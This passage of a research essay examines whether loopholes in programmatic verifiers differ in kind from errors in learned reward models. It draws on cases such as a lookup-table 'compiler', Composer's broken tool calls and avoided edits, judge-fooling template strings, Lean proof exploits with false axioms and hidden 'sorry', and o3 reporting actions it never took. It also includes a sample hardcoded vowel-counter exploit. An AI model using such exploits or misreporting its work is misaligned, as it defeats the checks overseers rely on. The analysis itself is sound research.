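# Do loopholes in automatic tests differ in kind from errors in learned reward models?

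## How written checks and learned graders score a model, and what is in dispute

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers apply it to language models after a first phase in which the models learn to predict text. The score is nearly always a stand-in for what the developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the standard examples of user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a stand-in for working code. Where the score doesn't match what the developers want, a model can raise it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

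Developers score a model's answers in two main ways. Some write a program that checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code. Others train a second neural network to predict how much people would approve of the answer. Models have exploited mistakes in both kinds of grader. Researchers disagree about whether these mistakes are one problem or two. Which view is right affects how much a developer can expect to gain from fixing a faulty test.

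### From a score to a changed model

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because mathematically it is a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. Training repeats a short loop, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes step by step. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, a grader scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The adjustment has the form

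$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $a$ on prompt $s$. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer likelier, and $\Psi$ measures how good the answer was. A positive $\Psi$ makes the answer more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely.

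In practice $\Psi$ usually comes from a comparison. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, the policy answers the same prompt several times, and each score $r_i$ becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a pass-or-fail task and one passes. The passing answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failing answer gets about −0.38. These values are the same whether the passing answer solved the problem or cheated, because the calculation uses only the grader's scores.

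*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of language models used as graders, states that a cheat can spread this way only if the policy produces it and the grader rewards it. Cheats can be very rare at the start. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the study's starting policy fell into any of 14 families of cheating pattern.

### One request, two graders

Take a request for a Python function that counts the vowels in a word. A *verifier*, meaning a written program that scores an answer, might run the function on "banana", "sky" and "education" and award 1 if the results are 3, 0 and 5, and 0 otherwise. An honest solution loops through the letters. This one also earns 1:

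```python
def count_vowels(word):
    return {"banana": 3, "sky": 0, "education": 5}.get(word, 0)
```

The code recognises the test inputs and contains nothing that counts vowels.

The same trick works on much larger tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build a C compiler, showing them one set of tests and hiding another. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but it passed only 53% of the visible tests, so the search procedure selected the table. Using the score to choose among candidate programs was enough to produce this result, without training a model.

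Answers to the vowel request could also be scored by a *reward model*, a neural network that developers train on human or AI judgements. They train it on pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, fitting it so that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 equals $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A reward model of this sort processes code as text and never runs it. An exploit aimed at it might be a function that omits the letter *u*, and so returns 4 for "education", but comes with a comment declaring the code correct, long variable names, an unused helper function and several paragraphs of technical explanation. That answer would fail the three unit tests. The lookup table passes them, but would look suspicious to almost anyone who read it.

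Experiments support the idea that padding of this kind raises scores. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took wrong solutions to programming-contest problems and changed only their appearance. Their graders were general-purpose language models asked for a verdict; the term *learned grader* covers these as well as reward models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 20.7% of the wrong C++ programs when they were unaltered, 36.5% when the comment "correct code" was added at the top, and 33.3% when the variable names were replaced with strings of 24 random letters. Adding unused functions had a less consistent effect. In Python, it made Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient towards wrong code and OpenAI's GPT-4o stricter. All of these models are old by now, and newer ones may well resist these particular tricks.

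Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models by rewriting ordinary answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering or heavier with jargon, then comparing the models' choices with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on vagueness and on jargon.

The lookup table and the padded answer are both *exploits*, ways of getting a high score without doing the intended task. A *loophole* is the gap in the grader that makes an exploit possible, and one loophole can allow several exploits. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (*Countdown-Code*, 2026) built a number puzzle with the puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let the policy edit both. One trained model rewrote the test so that it always passed, and another changed the target number to one it could reach. Because the puzzle has an exact answer, they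 could compute a true reward alongside the one used in training. They counted an attempt as cheating when the training reward was 1 and the true reward was 0.

A *false positive* is a wrong or dishonest answer that the grader accepts. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, writes this as $A(c) = 1$ and $T(c) = 0$, where $A$ is whether the verifier accepts an answer $c$ and $T$ is whether the answer is actually correct. A reward model gives a score but doesn't accept or reject the answer, so the term applies only once someone has set a passing score.

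A *patch* is a change to a grader or its surroundings that blocks one known exploit. *Maco-RL* (2026), a project to train agents on mixed tasks, reports that its models used Git, the version-control system, to retrieve the official fix for a bug they were supposed to fix themselves. The developers deleted the part of the Git history that exposed the fixes. They also isolated the protected test files and restored them, so that the agent's edits to them could not affect the final score. This second measure is closer to a *structural fix*, one that blocks a whole class of exploits, because it works against every way of tampering with those files, including ways nobody has thought of.

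### Why developers turned to written checks

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the leading Chinese developer DeepSeek, favoured written, rule-based checks wherever possible as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and kept a reward model for free-form answers and creative writing. The company went further in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with only two kinds of reward: an accuracy check, which compared final answers or ran code against test cases, and a check that the output followed the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says the company did not use a neural reward model because of the risk of reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining such a model takes extra resources and complicates the training process. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. This kind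 of training, now standard for reasoning models, is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The lookup-table compiler shows that "resistant" was too strong a word. DeepSeek's remark about retraining is more relevant to the present dispute. DeepSeek assumes that repairing an exploited reward model takes a lot of resources, and the preference for rules makes most sense if a faulty rule can be repaired with few.

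Developers now maintain learned graders alongside written checks, because many tasks have no answer that a program can verify. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that many open-ended settings rely on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model marks as met or unmet.

### Three separate claims

Arguments about loopholes tend to bundle together three claims that need separate defence:

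- Difference: loopholes in verifiers and errors in reward models are different in kind.
- Exhaustion: developers who keep patching a verifier will eventually run out of loopholes.
- Concealment: patching hides the loopholes it misses, because the cheating people can see stops and the rest goes on.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding-tool company Cursor, takes the optimistic position and likens each attempted hack to a bug report. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), takes the pessimistic position. It argues that reward models and verifiers share one flaw, since both reduce a complex human aim to a simple score, and that ad hoc patches are therefore insufficient.

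Someone can accept that loopholes differ in kind from reward model errors and still deny that developers will eventually run out of loopholes to fix. The vowel counter's loophole has a specific location, the three fixed words in a test file, and nothing in a reward model corresponds to that. But if the developer adds a fourth word, a table with four entries passes. If the developer switches to a thousand hidden words, the policy may find another gap, such as a verifier that accepts the right number printed on the screen in place of a returned value. Each gap is a separate bug with a definite repair, but there could still be endlessly many of them. Engineers permanently fix particular bugs in ordinary software and keep finding new ones in the same program for decades, and no one concludes from this that the bugs weren't real.

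Whether a test suite can run every possible input depends heavily on the size of the task. A suite can run all 256 inputs of a function that takes a single byte, but no suite can run every input to a C compiler. A lookup table that is right on all 256 inputs is a correct program, so using one doesn't exploit a loophole in that function's tests.

Concealment is also independent of difference, because it may hold for learned graders. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that scores computed on a fixed set of audit examples cannot show whether a reward model's bias has been removed or the pressure has moved onto another bias. If patching a verifier makes its remaining loopholes harder to find, that alone would not set verifiers apart from reward models. Concealment is in tension with exhaustion, since a verifier with no loopholes left has none to conceal,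 but patching could still obscure some loopholes for a while before removing them all.

### Four properties that would show a difference in kind

People sometimes claim a difference that is weaker than a difference in kind. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, a newsletter essay, says that overoptimization, training past the point where a higher score still means better work, has had a "distinct flavor" in each era of reinforcement learning. With human feedback it produced models that repeated gibberish, and with verifiable rewards it has produced models that are very effective and strange. These symptoms differ, but different symptoms can have the same cause. A difference in kind should show up in the errors themselves and in what happens when someone tries to fix them. A grader's errors can be checked for four properties, and they might have only some of them.

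1. *Where the error comes from.* A verifier's loophole comes from something a programmer wrote or left out. A reward model's error comes from patterns in its training data that nobody chose. In 2,500 training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of the two answers used list formatting, people had picked that one 65.5% of the time. For jargon the tilt was only 54.4%.

2. *Whether a person can read it.* Ray's catalogue of verifier bugs has entries such as "Accepts first number anywhere", and a programmer can find the line responsible. To show that reward models overrate jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues had to generate matched pairs of answers and collect three human judgements on each of 100 pairs. They could then name the tendency in plain words, but they had no line to point to.

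3. *Whether one repair removes it.* Ray's faulty code verifier accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring functions to return the right value, so that printing it no longer counted, cut this to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero on the same cases. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples chosen to counter the biases, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. These figures measure different things and do not compare directly. The relevant question is whether the targeted error disappears or only shrinks. Ray's experiment also flatters the verifier, because Ray had planted the bugs and knew what to fix.

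4. *Whether repairs add up.* Repairs add up if each one leaves the earlier ones intact and the total amount of exploitable error falls. In Ray's test of a verifier for tool calls, the structured requests by which a model operates other software, successive checks reduced the wrong calls accepted from 437 of 500 to 374, 187, 124, 62 and finally none. Lamparth and colleagues got a less happy result with a learned grader. They trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions dropped. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had started, so the repair itself had caused the new fault.

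## The case that verifier loopholes are bugs that can be found and fixed

A verifier is a piece of software, and programmers have a well-worn routine for faulty software. They reproduce the fault, find the code responsible, change it, and keep a test that will fail if the fault ever returns. The optimistic view of loopholes is that this routine works on verifiers too. The argument has five premises:

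- A loophole sits in code that a person can read.
- A developer who has seen an exploit can reproduce it.
- A developer can test a repair in both directions, since it must reject the exploit and still accept correct solutions.
- The repair lasts, because a written rule stays the same while the policy changes.
- A reward model has no corresponding line to edit.

The vowel counter fits all five. Its developer can confirm that the lookup table passes, then add a test that compares outputs on a thousand random words with those of a trusted function. The table will then always fail, and the loop that really counts vowels will always pass. A developer whose reward model overrates jargon can't add a test like this. If real loopholes behave like the vowel counter's, each exploit a model finds lets developers permanently improve the verifier with little work.

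### Cursor's two bug reports

Jackson and colleagues train Cursor's coding model, Composer, partly on its real use. About every five hours, Cursor turns customers' reactions to the current version into rewards, updates the weights and ships a new version. Jackson and colleagues accept that this increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit any part of the production system, including the way Cursor collects its data. But they think cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real customers are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

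One of their two examples concerns tool calls. Composer has to call tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to send a deliberately broken call on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the negative reward. Under the update formula, a discarded attempt contributes nothing, as if its $\Psi$ were zero, while a valid attempt that fails has a negative $\Psi$ and becomes less likely. Because probabilities must add up to one, broken calls can gain some of the probability that valid failed attempts lose, even though they never earn a reward. Cursor fixed this by changing one step in its data pipeline to keep the broken calls and count them as negative examples.

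The other example is less tidy. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to a customer's code, and it lost no reward for code it didn't write. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Suppose, for illustration, that a good edit scores 1 and a bad one scores −1. An edit with a 40% chance of being good is then worth −0.2 on average, and a question is worth 0, so asking gets more reward. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the incentive to ask never reversed, however many questions Composer asked. The rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor had left the incentive alone. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function.

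Jackson and colleagues attribute this to a quirk in the reward function. Every line of that function may have worked as its programmer intended, and the mistake was in the choice of what to reward. People can still read and change a rule like that, so the claim about readable code still holds. Testing the fix is harder than it is for deliberately broken tool calls, which are always wrong. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so somebody has to decide how many are too many.

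Cursor is also describing its own product, and both examples it chose ended well. Customers can only complain about cheating they notice. The post argues that a higher score means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want", but reward hacking happens when that condition fails.

### A loophole with no line of code behind it

Many verifiers contain a learned part. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta built to score agents in a simulated smartphone. It compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference solution. Details like the email's ID must match exactly. For free text, the verifier uses a language model to check whether the agent's wording is equivalent to the reference.

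When Froger and colleagues used this verifier as the training reward, the agent found a way past it on search tasks, where only the final message to the user counts. It filled that message with increasingly complex strings of code. For example, when asked which contact had the most events in the user's calendar, the agent said it had found the answer but then gave a long string of nested template commands and no name, and the judge accepted the reply. The researchers then added a general check on the message's style, using the same sort of judge, and saw no more hacking in their follow-up experiments.

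This exploit is easy to reproduce, and anyone who reads the message can see that it is nonsense. But no programmer wrote a rule that template code counts as a correct answer. The error came from the judge's weights, and the developers never located it there but blocked it from outside with another question. So a developer can repair a loophole without finding a line responsible for it, which weakens the premise that written code makes repair possible.

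Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier by altering reference solutions in ways they knew would either preserve or break them, then checking its verdicts. They write that these tests "only catch anticipated behaviors", so they also had people label 450 real runs. The verifier matched the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it accepted were successes. A language model given all the criteria and asked to judge whole runs by itself did much worse, with only 53% of the runs it accepted being successes. This is good evidence for putting written checks around a learned judge. It is weaker evidence of how well the verifier holds up under training, because the labelled runs came from various models attempting the tasks, and a policy that has learned over thousands of attempts what the judge accepts may behave quite differently.

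### Looking for loopholes before training

Cursor and Meta discovered these loopholes only after models had started exploiting them. Ray proposes that developers search for loopholes before training starts, using fuzzing, a security testing technique in which a program generates many awkward inputs to see what breaks. The fuzzer starts from tasks with known answers and produces bad responses, such as a maths answer that contradicts itself, a tool call with the same field entered twice, or a program that never stops running. Each response goes to two verifiers, one loose and one strict. If the loose verifier accepts a response that the strict one rejects, the developer has probably found a loophole, along with an input that triggers it.

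Ray planted eleven types of bug. As with code and tool calls, the strict maths verifier accepted no wrong answers. The first added check, which required a clearly marked final answer, cut the wrong answers accepted from 100 of 120 to 28. The second, which rejected contradictory answers, removed none of those 28, and the third, which compared numbers more exactly, removed them all.

The bugs were also easy to exploit. Sampling from a fixed pool of response templates, a search guided only by the reward found an exploit in the maths verifier within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four queries in all of them. A simple learning algorithm trained against that verifier reached an average reward of 0.97, but only 17% of its answers satisfied a stricter verifier. When trained against the stricter verifier, the same algorithm scored 0.91, all of it from answers that verifier accepted as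 correct. The algorithm could only choose among Ray's templates, though, so it could not invent new exploits.

The strict verifiers' zeros should be read with care, because every test case in the main runs for tool calls and code was wrong, and a verifier that rejected everything would have got the same perfect result. The widely available validator jsonschema came close to doing this when Ray tried it on 80 bad tool calls. It accepted none because it couldn't parse any. Two smaller experiments also included correct responses. In one, a strict code verifier rejected 16 wrong programs and accepted the 4 correct ones. In the other, an existing maths checker, math-verify, accepted all 40 correct answers but also 10 of 60 that Ray counted as wrong, where the right number appeared in the prose without a proper final answer. A stricter checker accepted the same 40 and none of the 60, although it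 failed to parse 24 of the 100 responses, compared with 10 for math-verify.

So the premise about two-way testing holds up well for cases that someone has thought to write down. Ray states that the strict verifier is only a stand-in for correctness and that a result of zero applies only to those cases.

### What a developer can edit

Lambert, who also writes Interconnects, divides overoptimization into three eras and describes a different problem in each. In the control era, when researchers trained simulated robots, the environments were brittle and the tasks unrealistic. A simulated cheetah meant to learn to run maximised its forward speed by turning cartwheels. In the era of human feedback, the reward functions were bad. In the present era of verifiable rewards, overoptimization damages how the model writes and explains itself.

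The cheetah's simulator was a written program, like a unit test. A researcher who wants to stop the cartwheels can change a rule in the simulator or the reward. A reward model that gives high scores to gibberish has no such rule to change, though retraining it may help. In this respect, verifiable rewards look more like the rewards of the control era than the learned reward models that came in between.

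Lambert's discussion of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, gives some support to the view that verifier loopholes can be fixed. The model sometimes reported actions it had never taken, and Lambert guesses that training had occasionally counted a fake tool call as a successful one. If so, developers can close the loophole by checking with the system that runs the tools, which can always confirm whether an action happened. Lambert is less hopeful about the model's strange language, which he says nobody can yet fix in a scalable way. He also suspects that OpenAI used language models as judges alongside the written checks. If he is right, some of o3's oddities may come from learned graders. All of this is one researcher's reading of a model whose training OpenAI has not fully described.

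### Proof checkers as the best case

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks every step. A lookup table of expected answers can pass a unit test, which tries only a few inputs, but it can't prove a Lean theorem about all whole numbers, because the proof has to cover every one. Lean is therefore a strong candidate for a verifier whose loopholes could all be fixed.

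However, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a given formal statement. Someone has to translate the problem into that statement, and other software has to pass proofs to the kernel and count the results. Loopholes have turned up in all of these places, and in the kernel itself.

In April 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model with record results on university competition problems. Lean Zulip's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a thread on the Lean users' forum, documents in detail how users discovered a loophole behind some of its proofs. The day after the release, a user noticed that two proofs in DeepSeek's paper relied on a command called `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing. Another user checked a set of DeepSeek's published proofs and at first reported no problem, because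 his tool depended on a warning that this version of Lean failed to give. About nine hours after the first complaint, users had traced the problem to a bug in Lean.

Rute (2025) explains how the exploit worked. The command searches for a way to finish a proof and, when it finds none, inserts a placeholder, `sorry`, for the missing part. Lean normally reports this. But if the proof also contained a particular kind of type mismatch, Lean 4.9.0 did not report the placeholder and never sent the proof to the kernel. The model had learned to produce this combination, which appeared in at least three proofs that DeepSeek had claimed. The premises about readable code and reproducible exploits hold almost perfectly here, and unpaid outsiders did the debugging.

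The Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, caught a larger case during training. Around step 80, the share of proofs that passed rose sharply. The checker confirmed that the code compiled and that the target theorem was intact, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem. The team had allowed this because legitimate proofs often need helper definitions. The model exploited it with nine kinds of trick. For instance, it could tell Lean to stop reading before the theorem, declare a false axiom and deduce the theorem from it, or redefine divisibility so that every number divides every other.

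The team wrote a parser that compares the structure of the submitted file with the original problem, put it into the reward, and resumed training from step 80. They then had a model from each training run attempt 1,024 problems:

| Checks passed | Faulty reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Code compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| ... and the theorem is intact | 999 | 702 |
| ... and the parser finds no tricks | 286 | 499 |

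The repair worked, and valid proofs went up by about three-quarters. But of the 702 proofs from the repaired run that would have satisfied the old checker, 203 still failed the new one, so 16 further steps of training had not fully eliminated the tricks. The last row of the table also relies on the repaired checker, so a tenth trick that got past the parser would be counted as a valid proof.

The kernel itself has had bugs. A release note from Lean (2026), dated 22 July, reports a flaw that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, Lean (2026) announced a fix for another flaw, which could be exploited even against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. Ramana Kumar had used AI to help produce a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about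 whole numbers, and that disproof exposed the flaw.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes at length a developers' account that seems to strongly support the fixable-bug view. The kernel had skipped one check on a certain kind of nested definition, so it accepted a false disproof. Another researcher reduced the disproof to a few lines, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report. But the account also describes a failure in nanoda, a checker written independently so that a mistake in one program will show up in the other. A week-old version of nanoda accepted the disproof too, because of a separate bug. A later Lean release note describes another kernel flaw, and nanoda had accepted the false proof in that case as well.

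Bugs also turn up outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a tiny fake proof by exploiting a bug in how it splits strings of text. Lean's developers have since patched it. People looking for bugs found this one and the two July ones with help from AI models, whereas the DeepSeek and Meituan exploits arose during training.

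Still, Lean's kernel has an advantage that few verifiers share, because its underlying theory defines exactly what it should accept. Lean's developers describe the Collatz flaw as a mistake in the program, not in that theory. In principle, a programmer could make the kernel match the definition completely and have nothing left to fix, whereas nobody has a comparable definition of a good edit to a customer's code.

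### When the statement is wrong

Even a perfect kernel would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five benchmarks, which produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the computer could prove there was an error, for example that the theorem was false or that its assumptions contradicted each other. Some errors come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a translator who forgets this can change a problem without noticing.

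A model in training can exploit contradictory assumptions, since anything follows from a contradiction. In another forum thread, Lean Zulip (2025), a user reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved one mistranslated school algebra problem this way, and suggests that reinforcement learning may have trained it to detect such errors.

A reader has to know what the problem was supposed to say to recognise the faulty line, even though the line is readable, is often the only one that matters, and takes a minute to correct. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistics in Lean, had three false target statements that its AI agent missed in several rounds of review. The agent kept leaving the proofs unfinished and proposing ever more drastic rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples showing that the statements were wrong. Meituan's team has two language models vote on whether a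 formal statement matches the original problem. Their pipeline therefore has a learned grader at its front end, at the one step the kernel cannot check.

### How long a repair lasts

A fixed bug stays fixed, but only for people who install the update. Newer versions of Lean no longer had the `apply?` bug when DeepSeek published its results, but DeepSeek was still using a version from the previous July. The nanoda developers had also fixed their bug a week before the Collatz flaw was reported.

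The same weakness can also reappear elsewhere. Besides the Git history, models in *Maco-RL* found finished code to copy in a build folder and a duplicate source directory, which the developers also had to remove. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published after its post about bug reports, describes deleting a feature from a working program and rewarding the model for rebuilding it. The model found a cache left behind by a type-checking tool, worked out its file format and recovered the deleted function's signature. On another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor diagnosed both cases with automated monitoring and says that training at this scale needs increasing care. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), which found exploits in 409 of 1,860 tasks, also notes that blocking one exploit can leave others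 open.

Deleting the cache would permanently close that route but would not affect the bytecode. A structural fix would be to build each environment without any trace of the answer, which requires the developer to know every place where ordinary programming tools leave traces.

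## The case that patching never closes the space and hides what it leaves

A developer who wants to remove every trace of the answer from a training environment has to know every place a trace could be. Pessimists about patching doubt that anyone can know this for a realistic task. They can accept that developers can repair any loophole they have seen, as Lean's developers did within an hour. But they deny that patching ever removes every loophole, and they expect the remaining ones to be the hardest to see.

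### Why repairs might never catch up

When a policy learns to return the lookup table for the vowel counter, the training process has worked as designed, and the fault is in the reward. If a developer blocks the table, the optimizer keeps searching for other ways to exploit the same imperfect reward. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), written at Alibaba, which trains coding agents, takes this position. It treats tests, rubrics and reward models as stand-ins for what people intend, and concludes that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched".

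A developer might hope to keep improving the reward until the gap stops mattering. One obstacle is the growing range of things a model can do. A model answering a maths question can choose only what to write. An agent with a terminal can also read files, install packages, search the web and edit tests, and it can combine these actions over hours of work. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that work done with $T$ tools has at least

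$$T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

separate aspects of quality, one for each tool and one for each pair that interacts, where $\alpha$ is the share of pairs that do. They also assume that checking an aspect always costs at least some fixed amount. The share of aspects that developers check then falls towards zero as tools multiply, unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. Suppose every pair interacts and the developer can afford five checks per tool. With ten tools, 50 checks cover 91% of the 55 aspects. With a hundred tools, 500 checks cover only 10% of 5,050.

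The argument depends heavily on the assumption of a fixed cost for each aspect, but running the tests on a machine the agent cannot reach protects them against every combination of tools at once. Wang and Huang prove that an agent will put too little effort into an unchecked aspect, which covers ordinary carelessness as well as cheating, so an unchecked aspect is not yet an exploit. Greater ability can also help with honesty. SpecBench, the benchmark that produced the lookup-table compiler, has 30 tasks ranging from a small parser to a whole operating system kernel. Zhao and colleagues found that every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did less well on the hidden ones, and that the gap was larger for smaller models.

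Another obstacle is that developers keep giving their models more computing power and more attempts, while the people who read transcripts and write patches work no faster than before. This difference in pace shrinks when machines help with the repairs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from Xiaomi, describes an agent that searched coding environments for exploits and found many that the developers had not seen during training. The developers repaired the environments and ran the agent again until it could find no more exploits. The Qwen Team argues that developers must keep rebuilding the verifier as the policy improves, because no fixed reward stays effective.

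Automation helps less with the shortage of information about what people intended. An attacking agent can show that a verifier accepts some answer, but somebody has to decide whether the answer is cheating. For example, reading a project's Git history is ordinary engineering, but copying the official fix out of it defeats the purpose of the task. The Qwen Team observes that people often cannot say everything they expected until a counterexample shows what they left out. Judgements about intent are scarce because they ultimately come from people, while a policy can get a practically unlimited number of scores for its attempts. If the right rule has endless exceptions, more computing power will not let a developer specify the ones they have not thought of yet.

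The team adds in a footnote that Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, independently supports its case. The theorem implies that no program can decide correctly, for every program it might receive, whether that program behaves as it should. A universal verifier must therefore sometimes accept a wrong program or reject a correct one. It can avoid ever accepting a wrong program by requiring a proof with each submission and rejecting anything without one. But it will then reject some correct programs, and, as with Lean, someone still has to state correctly what the proof must establish.

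None of this shows when patching will stop working. A pessimist can consistently believe that patching fails against unlimited optimization, that this limit may be very far off, and that developers can improve a great deal in the meantime. Some training tasks are impossible because a necessary file is missing, so the model can score only by cheating. Developers could let the model report such faults and then check the report. They could also spend more on verifiers, which are often much cruder than the models they score. They could keep an archive of old exploits to test against, and audit a random sample of passing answers with a more expensive check. Measures like these might keep cheating tolerable for years even if the pessimists are right about the limit.

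### The nearest unblocked strategy

An older argument is that an optimizer tends to respond to a patch by finding a similar plan that the patch doesn't cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, named this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a site for explaining such ideas, gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. As the AI becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. After each penalty, it turns to a similar plan, such as giving people cocaine, giving them a new drug that is on no list, or paying humans to administer heroin. The banned plan served the goal, and plans very like it tend to serve the goal almost as well.

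The argument applies only if the system is searching for whatever satisfies its goal, the goal fails to capture what people value, and the domain is too rich for anyone to list every plan similar to a banned one. Arbital gives noughts and crosses as a domain that isn't rich enough, since no other square works like the centre once the centre is banned. The function that takes a single byte isn't rich enough either, but a C compiler is.

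GRPO's advantage formula shows how a patch redirects training toward whatever still passes. Suppose that, of eight attempts at the vowel task, five return the lookup table, one uses a subtler exploit and two fail. The six passing attempts each get an advantage of about 0.58. If a patch makes the lookup tables fail, only the subtler exploit passes, and its advantage rises to about 2.65. An honest solution would get the same advantage if it were the only attempt to pass, so the patch's effect on the policy depends on whether honest solutions or other exploits are more common among its attempts.

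The Qwen Team's data fit this account. The team had removed later commits from the Git histories of its training tasks and had cut off network access where a task didn't need it. The agent still searched the history in 21% of attempts, but these passed slightly less often than average (56.6% against 60.0%). The agent tracked down a ready-made solution by other means in only 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those passed. These are correlations, and agents may have found solutions more often on easier tasks.

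Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, followed the cycle of exploit and patch for longer. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with the later amendments taken out. A language model wrote plans for scoring as highly as possible under the rules, and a second model simulated the results. After each round, the researchers turned every successful loophole into a written patch, and any later plan that violated a patch earned nothing. In the systems based on real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the amendments had closed. Without training, the same model found 43% when given the growing list of patches.

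They then extended five of these simulations from 10 rounds to 100. New loopholes kept accumulating to the end, and later plans often reused an old mechanism while sounding more compliant with the patches. Scores mostly peaked early, though, so the later loopholes were generally worth less. The experiment is good evidence that shallow patches don't exhaust the loopholes in a rich set of rules. It is much weaker evidence about structural fixes to code, because the patches were sentences, many of which addressed an exploit's wording without touching its mechanism, and the researchers never changed the underlying scoring rule.

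Patches can also create loopholes. A reader commenting on Stuart Armstrong's essay *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes the computer scientist Douglas Lenat on Eurisko, a program Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame. Eurisko exploited a rule that let damaged warships trade places with fuel ships at the rear. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat reports that the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole let a fleet sink its own damaged ships so that they would not slow it down.

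Armstrong proposes having the AI learn the general rule behind a set of patches. A cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase gets the patch "don't break any white vases". It then breaks a blue one and gets another patch, and so on for each colour. A better robot would infer from the first few patches that it shouldn't break any vases. This might work well, but a network that infers from examples what people would forbid is a learned grader. The developer would be replacing a list of separate loopholes with errors of generalisation, which can't be traced to a line of code.

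Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, replied beneath the Arbital entry. He agreed that a system which maximises a goal subject to ad hoc penalties looks "totally doomed", but thought that reasonable people would mostly not build one. Many verifier patches have this form, such as deleting one cache or forbidding one command. Others restate the requirement. For example, testing the vowel counter on a thousand freshly generated words defeats lookup tables without banning them, because it comes closer to checking what the developer wants. The nearest-strategy argument is much stronger against bans on particular exploits than against patches that restate the requirement.

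### What the theorem on hackable rewards proves

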